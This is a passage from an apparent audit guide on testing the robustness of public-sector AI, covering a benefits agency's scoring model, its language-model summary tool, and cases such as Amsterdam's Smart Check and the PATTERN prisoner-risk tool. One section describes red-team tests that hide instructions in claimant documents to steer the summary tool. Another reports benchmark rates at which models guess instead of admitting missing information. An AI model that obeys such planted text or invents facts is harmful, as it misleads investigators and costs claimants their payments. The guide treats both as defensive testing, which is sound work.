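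A limit of zero makes sense for missing payroll data, because a simple software rule can detect every blank field, but not for a language model's omissions, because the agency would either fail every test or stop looking for omissions. DTA also warns that when a system's output varies, a single run may not show whether it passes, so testers may have to repeat each case and set a threshold over the repeats.

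### Published default limits

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), is unusual in giving numerical thresholds. For high-risk services, which include benefits triage, it sets a minimum of 92% correct outputs on a test set and a maximum of 2% unsupported statements in generated text. Departments may set stricter limits but need a governance board's approval for looser ones. CDDO labels the document a "reference release", so an auditor should check that a department has adopted it before using it as a criterion.

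The 92% accuracy figure is a poor fit for the invented agency, because overall accuracy can favour a system that flags nobody. On a test set with the agency's own mix of claims, a model that makes 2,000 flags would reach 92% only if about 1,400 of them (70%) were right. A model three times better than chance gets only 30% of its flags right. CDDO itself warns that accuracy is "not a single number". The 2% limit on unsupported statements is more useful, and the agency has adopted it. But it does not cover omissions. A summary that left out the cleaner's letter about her second job would pass, so the agency had to add its own limit on omissions.

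Whatever its source, the limit has to be set before the test is run, because people who have already seen a result tend to choose a limit that it meets. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for the British public sector, has teams write down their targets, including the highest acceptable error rate, while they are still planning the project. An auditor can compare the date of the limit with the date of the first test run.

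### How much testing the stakes justify

A tool that searches internal guidance does not need the same testing as a model that can stop someone's rent money. Boban suggests judging the stakes by the effect on legal rights and safety, the scale of use and the novelty of the technology. When the stakes are low, an agency can use lighter checks, but it still needs to test. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), which announced the framework, also says that not every project needs every test.

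CDDO's reference model sets robustness requirements in four tiers. The lowest requires only an evaluation on stored cases, away from the live service. The next adds checks for drift and for whether the system's stated confidence matches its results. The third, for high-risk services, requires formal validation and a gradual release, in which a new version handles 5% of cases, then 25%, then all of them. The critical tier requires an independent test campaign.

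A system's tier can be disputed. Benefits triage is in the high tier, but the critical tier covers vulnerable people and statutory functions, which make up much of a benefits agency's work. The summary tool's tier is even more open to dispute. A supplier might point out that CDDO gives "low-stakes summarisation" as an example of the lowest tier, but the agency's investigators may read only the summary, so the tool should have the same tier as the decision it informs. An auditor should ask for the written classification and the reasons for it, because inadequate testing will look sufficient if the tier is too low.

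Deeper testing means more cases, more kinds of change, harsher conditions and more frequent repetition. It also means that the people who test the system are more independent of the people who build it. DTA requires some independence at every level of risk.

### The 44 requirements of Owotogbe and colleagues

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published the most thorough attempt so far to list what a robustness audit should cover. They selected 74 papers from 2,890 records, drew 43 requirements from those papers and had 128 practitioners rate each one. Agreement ranged from 72% to 88%. Comments from two respondents led to a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

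Several of the requirements bear directly on writing robustness claims:

- The scope should set out the boundary of the system, the changes it must withstand and the exclusions.
- The description of intended use should include the operating conditions and the uses that fall outside the assessment.
- Test data should cover the relevant groups and rare cases, in sufficient numbers.
- Thresholds should suit the field in which the system works.

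The late addition concerns parts from other companies. It matters to the invented agency if its supplier rents the language model from another company, which could change it overnight. The auditor should identify such dependencies, work out what would happen if they failed or changed, and report how a lack of access limits the conclusion.

The survey is weak evidence that the list works. The researchers sent 1,720 invitations to people they found on GitHub and LinkedIn. Of the 128 whose answers they used, 81% had at most three years of experience in assessing robustness, and only 42 had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. The high agreement is also not very informative, because few people will object to good data or clear documentation. Every requirement got at least 72%, so the ratings don't help an auditor with three weeks decide which ones to drop. The researchers acknowledge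 that nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit.

The Netherlands Court of Audit did try out its own, more general framework on three algorithms the Dutch government was using, ranging from decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues report in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that the framework let them assess the risks of all three. They also learned that an algorithm is seldom isolated, since different people use several of them at different stages of a process. An auditor could reasonably plan the audit with the Dutch framework and use the 44 requirements to look for gaps. It would be unfair to fail an agency for not meeting one of the 44, because they are so new and untried.

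### The records behind each robustness claim

If an agency has tested a robustness claim properly, the work leaves records. Boban's framework and the requirements of Owotogbe and colleagues ask for much the same ones:

| Record | What the auditor should find in it |
|---|---|
| Test plan | The robustness claim, the method, the limit, and who approved the limit and when |
| Data description | The source of the test cases, the period and groups they cover, and anything the testers removed or altered |
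| Results by version | Every run, including the failures, with the exact version and settings |
| Failures and fixes | The cause of each failure, the correction and the retest, or the name of the person who accepted the problem |
| Sign-off | Who let the system into service, on what evidence and with what conditions |
| Monitoring log | Measurements from the live service, alerts, outages and what staff did about them |
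| Triggers for retesting | The changes that require a new test, and who decides |

CDDO names five triggers for retesting: a change to the instructions or configuration, retraining, a new version, a supplier's replacement of the underlying model, and an update to the documents a system draws on. If a supplier changes the model behind a high-risk service, the department should pause the service until it has validated the new model. The invented agency should add outside changes to the list, such as a new benefit law or a jump in rents. It need not retest after every trivial edit, and some practitioners in the survey warned against doing so.

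A summary of the records can be wrong, so an auditor needs to see the records themselves. At the Australian Taxation Office, ANAO examined 14 models that had recently gone into service. Of the models' 33 design documents, 15 had no evidence of approval, yet staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 had been "reviewed and accepted". The office kept old versions of its code but had not properly documented what was needed to reproduce a result, which also requires the data from that time. It had clearly defined the business problem for 12 of the 14 models, but ANAO found no evidence that it continued to monitor the performance of any of them.

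The best check on a set of records is to follow one robustness claim from the purpose to the result. Suppose the agency did have records on missing payroll data. The auditor starts with the words "as few enquiries as possible into correct claims" and finds the matching robustness claim. The test plan, dated 3 March, says the model must not score any claim with missing payroll data. A week later, the testers blanked the payroll field in 500 closed claims, and version 3.1 scored 12 of them. According to the failure log, the feed sometimes sends a space where the field should be empty, and the model read the space as zero. The supplier corrected this in version 3.2, which scored none in a second run, and the head of the service signed on 2 April. In June the feed failed for two days, and the monitoring log lists about 300 claims that went to officials instead of being scored.

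If last night's scoring log shows version 3.4 but the test was run on a different version, the auditor has to ask what changed and whether anyone repeated the test. The auditor should also work backwards, from a real claim that the model scored last month to the tests of the version that scored it. This catches cases where an agency has excellent documents for a system it no longer runs.

The agency has so far documented only the system's purpose. The auditor can still draft the five rows with the agency's managers, then send them to the supplier and ask which ones it has tested. The supplier may have results that nobody at the agency thought to request.

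## Tests for models that score or predict

If the supplier answers, it will probably send an accuracy figure from closed claims. That figure is a useful baseline, because most robustness tests change one thing (a value, a data feed, the year the claims come from) and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that results are hard to compare when testers choose different changes, severities, data sets or limits, so the record of any test should state all four.

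### Small changes to the data

A perturbation test makes small, realistic changes to inputs and counts how often the outcome changes. The testers score a set of closed claims, alter them, score them again, and compare each claim's two results. They don't need to know the correct outcomes, but they have to decide beforehand what effect each change should have on the result.

Rounding a wage to the nearest pound should not move a claim across the cut-off. If someone types a rent of 6,500 instead of 650, the system should query the entry, so an unchanged score would be a failure. A missing payroll field should stop the agency's model from scoring the claim. Late data are harder to spot because every value looks plausible. To simulate them, testers pair last month's payroll figure with this month's declared income and count how many people with an ordinary pay rise now look dishonest.

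Suppose the testers take 1,000 closed claims, of which the model flagged 50. They change the income on each claim by a random amount of up to 2%, too little to affect entitlement, and run the model again.

| | Flagged after the change | Not flagged after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Not flagged before | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

The model treated 988 of the 1,000 claims the same way both times, so agreement is 98.8%. Suppliers will want to feature that figure prominently, but it is high mainly because 946 of the 988 are claims the model flagged neither time. Most of those probably score too low for any rounding to bring them near the cut-off. Agreement would still have been 90% if the change had moved all 50 flags to people the model had not flagged before.

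Of the 50 original flags, 8 (16%) disappeared. This figure matters more to claimants because a flag delays their payment. Whether those 8 people got their rent money on time depended on something like how their employer rounded figures, and an official could not have explained the delay by anything related to their entitlement. Another 4 people, whom the agency had not flagged, would have had their payments held. At the same rates, 320 flags a year would disappear and 160 new ones would appear. The 12 changes in 1,000 claims (1.2%) also exceed the agency's own limit of 0.25%.

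Some claims will inevitably cross the cut-off because their scores are close to it. A drop from 81 to 79 is unsurprising, but a drop from 95 to 40 after a 2% change in income probably indicates a defect. A good record therefore lists the old and new score of every claim that crossed the cut-off, along with the altered value and the model version. It also counts lost and gained flags separately, because the total fell only from 50 to 46 and comparing totals alone would have missed most of the changes.

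The test can still mislead. Testers often alter one field at a time, whereas a payroll fault usually damages several fields on the same claim. They may also spread errors evenly across all claimants when real errors are concentrated among people with several employers. With only 50 flags tested, the true share that would vanish could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%.

### The same claim twice

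A repeatability test checks whether a claim gets the same score every time. Testers save a few hundred claims exactly as the model received them. They submit each one several times, on different days, alone and in the nightly batch, and on every server the live service uses. A scoring model like the agency's normally involves no randomness after training, so the scores should match, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. If they don't, something around the model has changed, perhaps a software library or a table of local rents that the system uses in scoring.

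The record should include the saved inputs. If the tester fetches each claim from the live database for every run, the claim's details may change between runs, for example when a claimant reports a new address. Some systems also store the first score and return it without running the model again, so identical scores may not show that the model is consistent. The log should show a new calculation for each run.

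### Extreme and rare claims

Testers should run the model on rare cases, which may be missing from its training data. A benefits agency may see a family with eleven children, or a self-employed driver whose expenses exceed his earnings, about once a year. Before the tests, experienced officials should list such cases and write down what ought to happen in each. The list should include values on either side of every legal limit, such as savings one pound below and one pound above the point where entitlement ends. It should also include ordinary facts that seldom occur together, such as a cleaner having two jobs with overlapping payroll records.

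The type of model affects what can go wrong. A set of decision trees treats any value outside the range of its training data like the nearest value within that range. A mistyped income of ten million therefore gets the same score as the highest income in the training data, and the score looks normal.

A good test record explains where each hand-picked case came from and why it was included. Testing on these cases can reveal failures but can't measure how common they are, because the cases are not a representative sample of the caseload. Passing 29 of 30 therefore doesn't show that the system is 97% reliable. The auditor should ask what happened in the failed case and how many real claims resemble it.

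### Data feeds that stop or change format

To test a feed, the agency needs a copy of the service that it can safely break. Testers cut the payroll feed, deliver half a file, deliver yesterday's file again, swap the day and month in dates, and send incomes in pence instead of pounds. For each fault, the plan states what the system should do and how quickly. The most useful measure is how many claims the model scores before someone catches the fault. If an alarm takes two working days to reach anyone, the model will already have scored about 300 claims.

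A complete stop in the data feed is the easiest fault to detect, so passing a test for it can make a system look more robust than it is. If yesterday's file is sent again by mistake, it has the right columns, the right number of rows and believable values. If one large employer starts reporting pay in pence instead of pounds, a few hundred absurdly high incomes arrive in an otherwise normal file. A system can pass every test that uses blank fields and still miss both of these faults.

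Some faults produce no error message. In American federal prisons, staff reassess each prisoner's risk of reoffending by pressing a button that makes a tool collect the data from the prison database. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Prisons* (2026) reports that staff sometimes pressed the button and the system recorded no assessment. Officials replied that they had fixed most of these problems or traced them to an individual's record. The benefits agency could catch a fault like this by checking each morning that every claim it received has either a score or an assigned official.

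### A day without the model

An outage drill tests whether the service can carry on without the model and then return to normal. The agency switches scoring off for a day, and officials go back to ordinary checks. Someone measures how many claims they finish, how long claimants wait, and how many mistakes a second official finds.

At 40,000 claims a year, about 154 arrive each working day. If an ordinary check takes half an hour, a day without the model creates 77 hours of work, enough to take eleven officials away from their normal jobs. Those officials also need to know how to check a claim. HMRC judged its payroll check too complicated for temporary staff, and an agency that retired its old checklist four years ago may also struggle to find people who can do the work.

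The restart needs testing as well. The model may flag people in the backlog whom an official cleared the day before, making them wait twice, or it may skip the backlog altogether. The record should therefore track each claim from the start of the outage until its payment or referral, and list who took part in the drill and when. A drill that the agency announces a month ahead and holds on a quiet day with its best staff shows that manual work is possible, but not that the service could cope in its busiest week.

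### Applicants who learn the rules

Some claimants will try to work out what triggers an investigation. A gaming test checks whether someone could lower their score without changing the facts that determine entitlement. The testers might take 100 closed claims in which investigators found a deliberate false statement. They change only what a claimant controls, such as the declared figures, the day of submission or the choice of documents, and count how many claims they can bring below the cut-off for investigation.

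The result depends heavily on what the testers assume an applicant can know and do, which Owotogbe and colleagues call a threat model. Someone who has seen the list of inputs and can resubmit the form twenty times will do far better than someone who is guessing. A record that leaves out these assumptions is almost useless. Developers who test their own model may look for clever numerical tricks and overlook simple ones, like withdrawing a claim and submitting it again.

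Gaming may show up in the live service as clusters, such as many applicants declaring savings just below a legal limit or an unusual number of claims scoring just below the model's cut-off. A cluster can also be innocent. If a charity advises tenants to leave service charges out of their rent because the form is confusing, thousands of honest claims may change at once. Gaming also harms honest applicants, because they make up a larger share of the people the model flags once dishonest applicants learn to stay under the cut-off.

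### Later periods, other regions and calibration

A model that passes all these tests can still fail when the caseload changes. To test for this distribution shift, developers can train the model on claims up to the end of 2023, fix the cut-off, and then test it on 2024 and 2025 separately. Holding back a random fifth of the claims from all years doesn't test for it, because the model has already trained on claims from every year in the test. The dates in the data description show which method the developers used.

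In a regional test, the developers train the model without one region's claims and then test it on that region. Suppose investigators find errors in 30% of flagged claims elsewhere but only 15% in the excluded region. The model may depend on patterns specific to the regions it was trained on, or the excluded region's investigators may define errors more strictly. To tell the two apart, a second team can recheck a sample of claims from both places.

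A model is well calibrated if the chance of error that each score represents matches the share of claims in which investigators find an error. If a score of 90 means a 45% chance of error, according to the supplier's guide, about 45 in every 100 claims with that score should contain one. Testers group claims into score bands and compare the predicted error rate in each band with the rate investigators found. Calibration can get worse even while the model still ranks claims correctly. For example, a jump in rents might raise every score by five points. The riskiest claims would still come first, but many more people would score above a fixed cut-off.

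All of these tests need a random sample of claims that the model did not pick, so that auditors can count the errors it missed as well as its false flags.

Testers should repeat the comparisons for different groups of claimants and name the measure they use, because two reasonable measures can give opposite results about which group fares worse. In Amsterdam, a welfare model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality, against 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch applicants and 33.3% of the others. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't equalise every such measure, so someone has to choose which ones to prioritise.

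### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city developed the model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of investigations, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and documents, and the city ran further analyses for the newsroom on data the city could not legally share. The model scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant, which did not explicitly include gender or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

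The city tested more carefully than many agencies do. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, for example by giving more weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had not needed investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

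In the summer of 2023, the city let the adjusted model screen all incoming applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam gives April to July in its algorithm register.) The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and investigators were about as likely to find a problem as under the old manual process. The city found the system neither fair nor effective, according to an article on the Pulitzer Center's website, and announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot.

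Poor calibration probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of the real caseload. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a problem in a data set where half the cases had one. The odds are then 56 to 44, or about 1.27. If only 7% of ordinary applications have a problem and nothing else differs, multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives about 0.1, which is a chance of roughly 9%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true share, but it agrees with Lighthouse Reports' view that the cut-off, which the city could have raised, was too low.

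The reversed bias is harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021, and the city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement. The developers had also corrected one difference without correcting others, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The published figures can't separate these causes. The model completely replaced manual screening during the pilot, so there were no manually screened applications from the same months for comparison. When the city reran the analysis, it also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. An auditor could have found this problem before the pilot by asking for a rerun.

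The pilot showed that the model was not ready, and the city stopped. But the people the model wrongly flagged that summer faced real investigations, in which officials could ask for bank statements or visit their homes. The benefits agency could reduce that risk by having the model score new claims for three months while staff still choose whom to investigate. The agency would also have to check a sample of the claims the model flags, without holding up anyone's payment.

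### Monitoring and the population stability index

Every week between tests, the agency should record the share of blank entries in each field, the spread of scores, the number of flags, and the number of closed investigations that found an error. It should record these for the whole caseload and for each of the main groups. Each measure needs a limit and a named person who acts when the measure crosses it.

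Investigations take weeks, so many organisations monitor the scores for early signs of trouble. Banks commonly use the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each score band now with the share when developers built the model. If *a* is a band's current share and *e* is its original share, the index is the sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares have not changed. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

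Suppose the agency's scores have moved like this:

| Score | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| 51–80 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Above 80 | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.059 |

The share of claims above the cut-off has doubled, so flags have risen from 2,000 to 4,000 a year and another 2,000 households have their payments held. The monitoring report still describes the population as stable, because the index is about 0.06 and the alarm is set at 0.1.

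The index misses this because it adds up change across all the bands, and the flagged band is small. If extra flags came from the two lower bands in proportion to their size, the agency could reach about 5,500 flags a year before the index hit 0.1. Chance is also a poor explanation for a value of 0.06, because with about 770 claims a week and three bands, it would take the index above roughly 0.008 only about one week in twenty.

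Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) that the usual limits for the index ignore the number of cases and the number of bands. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period but not in the other. It cannot distinguish a change in the people from a change in the measurements, so the agency would still have to find out whether rents had risen or a feed had switched to pence. Results near a limit are also unstable. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) reports a simulation of a shift designed to score about 0.25, in which 27.5% of the samples scored below 0.25.

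Ordinary significance tests have the opposite fault when the numbers are large, because they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test finds the change statistically significant. They also discuss comparing the largest relative change in any band with a limit the organisation sets. For the agency, that change is 100%, in the band above 80, which would exceed any sensible limit. The measure is too sensitive when there are many tiny bands, but the agency can apply it to the flagged band alone by counting flags each week and asking why if the count rises from 40 to 60.

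Measuring the scores cannot show whether the flags are right. Two changes in the caseload can also offset each other, so that the scores stay steady while the model relies on different facts. The inputs therefore need to be monitored too.

### PATTERN, a tool with repeated revalidation

American federal prisons use PATTERN, a points system that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Its developers used machine learning to choose up to 15 items, such as age and criminal history, and to set their weights. Separate scales for men and women predict any reoffending and violent reoffending, and the total points place each person at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release or transfer for every 30 days they take part in programmes, and five more days if they stay at minimum or low risk. The law requires the Department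 of Justice to review and validate the system every year, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026) still requires risk assessments.

The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes mistakes that outside consultants found in the tool during the first review. The developers had meant to count completed programmes but had counted participation. They had treated each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme. They had also used prisoners' age at release, but prison staff used age at assessment when scoring them. The institute postponed the revalidation until the tool was corrected.

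When the consultants re-estimated the model with corrected data, 37 of its 60 item weights changed and about 10% of prisoners moved to a different risk level. Among men, 5,130 (4.2%) crossed the line between low and medium risk, above which prisoners don't get the extra credits. The overall percentage understates the effect on the people with most to lose, as it did in the perturbation test. Of the 36,804 men the old version had rated low risk, 2,337 (6.3%) moved to a higher risk level.

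These mistakes did not show up in the old version's headline accuracy. The institute's main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The faulty version's AUC was between 0.77 and 0.79, about as good as the corrected version's.

The developers had trained the corrected version on people released from 2009 to 2013, and the consultants then tested it on people released in later years. The results for men come from the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), except for the last row, which comes from its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Reoffending here means a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years.

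| Fiscal year of release | Men | AUC | Reoffended, minimum risk | Reoffended, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 63,848 | 0.784 | 10.8% | 73.6% |
| 2016 | 36,758 | 0.790 | 10.4% | 73.9% |
| 2017 | 33,168 | 0.789 | 11.3% | 74.8% |
| 2019 | 35,136 | 0.775 | 9.6% | 77.5% |

The government moved the boundaries between the risk levels in 2022, so the last two columns of the 2019 row are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The table is still good evidence that the tool's ranking remains accurate over time, and few public systems have similar evidence.

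The AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people. In the 2019 group, the AUC for any reoffending was almost identical for women (0.776) and men (0.775), but the tool had placed 64% of the women who reoffended in the two lower risk levels, compared with 30% of the men who did. That difference depends on where the boundaries between risk levels lie, which does not affect the AUC.

Differences between racial groups also changed while the overall figures barely did. Relative to white men, the general scale did not significantly overpredict reoffending by Black men in the 2014–15 group, but it overpredicted by 2% in the 2016 group and 3% in the 2017 group. The shares of men at each risk level changed so little between the first and last groups that the stability index would be below 0.001. GAO reports that the overprediction for Black men and women had worsened again by the 2024 review.

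The revalidations also don't test how scores are assigned in practice, because the researchers calculate each person's score from stored records instead of using the score that staff gave at the time. In November 2020, when staff still filled in the form by hand, the bureau compared their results with a computer's and found a different risk level for more than 20% of prisoners. It automated the scoring in August 2021. One mismatch remained in the 2024 review. The bureau counted people on a waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as participants, but the researchers treated them as non-participants when testing the tool.

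The three-year wait for outcomes also makes the evidence old. The latest revalidation that GAO listed in January 2026 covers people who left prison by September 2019, four months before staff began using PATTERN. But if the benefits agency's investigations take two months, it can compare scores with outcomes every quarter, using the scores it used to hold up people's payments.

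## Tests for language-model assistants and for staff review

The agency's summary tool needs its own tests because it produces prose. A tester can submit a claim to the scoring model twice and check whether the two scores match. But two summaries of one file can differ in almost every sentence and both be right, or they can be identical except that one omits a sentence, and that omission can lose a claimant her rent money. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file may get a complete summary one day and an incomplete one the next. The company that supplies the model can also replace it without anyone at the agency changing the software.

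### Comparing a summary with its file

A tester can check a summary against a list of facts, since there is no single correct summary to compare it with. Before the test, two experienced officials read each file and list every declared fact that affects entitlement, with its page number. The file of the cleaner with two jobs might contain 14 such facts, including her second job, which she declared in a letter on page 61.

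The grader then checks each fact on the list against the summary to find omissions, and each statement in the summary against the file to find invented facts. The testers should also decide beforehand how to count a distorted fact, such as a job that ended in May but appears in the summary as having started then.

The agency allows at most 2% of summaries to omit an important fact. To meet that limit for files with 14 important facts, the tool must include each fact about 99.9% of the time, assuming its chance of including each one is independent of the others. If it included each fact 98% of the time, about a quarter of the summaries would omit at least one.

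### Repeated runs and reworded requests

Suppose the tool leaves out the cleaner's letter in one run out of ten. A single test run then has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ten runs have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of exposing it, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. No agency will run every file that many times. An agency might sensibly run 200 ordinary files once each, to estimate the overall failure rate, and 20 difficult ones 30 times each. The record should list the results for each file, since an overall rate could hide one kind of file that fails half the time.

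The summary tool follows the agency's standing instructions, not requests typed by investigators, so testers should make their changes to those instructions and to the files. They can change "list all income" to "describe the claimant's income", put the documents in a different order, or replace a tidy letter with a badly spelled one that contains the same facts. The summary should give the same facts each time, even if its wording changes.

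Where staff type their own questions, several officials should each write the same question in their own words. Some versions should be leading questions, such as "She has no other job, has she?", because a hurried investigator will ask questions like that and the model may give the answer they suggest.

### Long files and bad scans

A good test of long files puts the cleaner's letter on page 3, page 40 and page 78 of otherwise identical files and compares how often the tool omits it. The testers then make the scan worse by tilting it, fading it or turning it upside down. If the tool can't read a page, it should identify the page so that the investigator can open it. The tool fails dangerously if it writes a fluent summary with no sign that anything is missing.

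Long documents are still hard for the best models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, reported results for a benchmark built on 100 PDF files with 4,592 pages. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model got credit for a task only if it met every criterion for that task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got credit for 33.2% of tasks. In November, the firm reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4%, in line with the highest scores so far (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The model scored only 28.0% at a setting that lets it reason for longer.

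These figures don't predict the agency's omission rate, because the tasks demand expert reasoning and the marking is strict. With about 13 criteria per document, a model that met each one 92% of the time would meet all of them only about a third of the time. But the agency's limit on omissions is strict in the same way, because a single missing fact can mislead an investigator.

### Questions the tool should decline

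Some questions have no answer in the file. If the file doesn't mention a partner, the tool's response to "When did her partner move out?" should be that no partner is mentioned. Missing information is also a problem in summaries, for example when a file has no tenancy agreement and the tool fills in a plausible rent. Other questions, such as "Is this claimant lying?", are outside the tool's role because the agency's purpose statement leaves the decision to the investigator.

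Testers should mix such questions with ones the file does answer, and count both guesses and needless refusals, because a tool that declines everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions, measures guessing in a similar way. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and missing answers.

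### Instructions hidden in documents

The agency's security team tests whether a claimant could steer the summary with a hidden instruction. The team adds instructions to copies of closed files, in different places and forms, and compares the summaries with those of the original files. Any change in the reported facts counts as a failure.

The test also needs harmless documents that resemble attacks. When a claimant writes "please disregard my last letter", the tool should report that she withdrew it. A filter that deletes every such sentence would remove a fact that affects her entitlement.

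The record should describe the attempts and who devised them, and the team should repeat the test with new attempts. The possible damage also depends on what the tool can do. A tool that can only write text can mislead an investigator, but one that can also change a claim record could alter a payment.

### Grading by people and by models

When people grade the summaries, two officials should mark each one separately, without knowing which version of the tool wrote it, and a third should settle disagreements. If the two often disagree, the definition of an important fact is probably too vague. At 45 minutes a summary, two officials need 300 hours between them to grade 200 summaries. Many testers therefore use a second language model as the grader, which also needs testing.

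Suppose officials have already marked 200 summaries and found an omission in 20 of them. A grading model marks the same set:

| | Grader reports an omission | Grader reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, according to the officials | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No omission | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 21 | 179 | 200 |

The grader's verdicts match the officials' on 91.5% of the summaries, and it failed 10.5% of them, close to the true rate of 10%. But it missed 8 of the 20 omissions, and 9 of the 21 summaries it failed were complete, so the total was close only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. If the supplier improved the tool until just 2% of summaries omitted something, the same grader would fail about 6%, because it would still fail one complete summary in twenty, and the agency would reject a version that met its limit.

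An auditor should therefore ask for a table like this one as well as the agreement figure. The officials' sample must include plenty of summaries that the grader passed, since the omissions it misses are among them. It should also contain enough failures to learn from. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), which tests language models for bias, checked its model grader by having people rate answers in the same categories. It oversampled answers that the grader had scored as badly biased. Each survey also included two identical texts to catch raters who weren't paying attention. The raters read versions of the answers that a language model had condensed. Doing the same would invalidate a test for omissions, because a rater can find those only by looking at the file.

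Models that choose the better of two summaries can also favour whichever comes first or whichever comes last. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) recorded how often a judging model did this. Testers can detect it by showing the model each pair in both orders. The human-written summaries in that study were about 100 words long, so its results may not carry over to a one-page summary of an 80-page file.

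In Artificial Analysis's benchmark of legal work, a panel of three judges marks each document criterion by criterion and checks it against the source documents. A document that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. The agency could adopt the same rule. It should also record the version of any grading model, because a new grader can change the measured failure rate even if the tool stays the same.

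### When the supplier changes the model

The agency's test results apply to the language model it tested, and leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The table draws mainly on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In the table, "effort" is the setting for how long a model reasons before it answers.

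| Model (company) | Effort setting | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |

A rate of 59% is calculated only from the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. At high effort, Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, which is less than 5% of the total. The questions also test what a model remembers, whereas the agency's tool is given the file. None of these percentages can replace the agency's own tests.

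They do show why a change of model calls for retesting. When GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra, its score on the firm's general index of ability rose by five points, but its rate of guessing also rose, from 50% to 59%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the previous upgrade, to GPT-6 Astra, had cut the rate from 92% to 51% on an older set of questions. The results for GPT-6.2 Sol are even more relevant to a summary tool. It gained two points on the general index but lost 14 on a test of questions about software, where it was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts. The agency's summaries could therefore get worse even if the supplier truthfully said that the new model was better.

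The settings need the same care as the model, since Carbon guessed almost three times as often at high effort as at medium.

A supplier's own figures are a poor substitute for retesting. OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed the figure on the day it launched the model. It told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Variation of that size would be larger than the agency's 2% limit. Artificial Analysis found a rate of about 50% for the same model, which suggests that it and OpenAI were using "hallucination rate" to mean quite different things.

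To retest with little extra work, the agency can keep its 200 files and their fact lists, and run the old and new models on them before the switch. This only works if the contract gives the agency notice of changes and keeps the old model available until the switch. Otherwise the agency can run a few of the saved files every week and look for a jump in omissions, but investigators will already have read some of the new summaries by the time a jump appears.

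### The Home Office's asylum summaries

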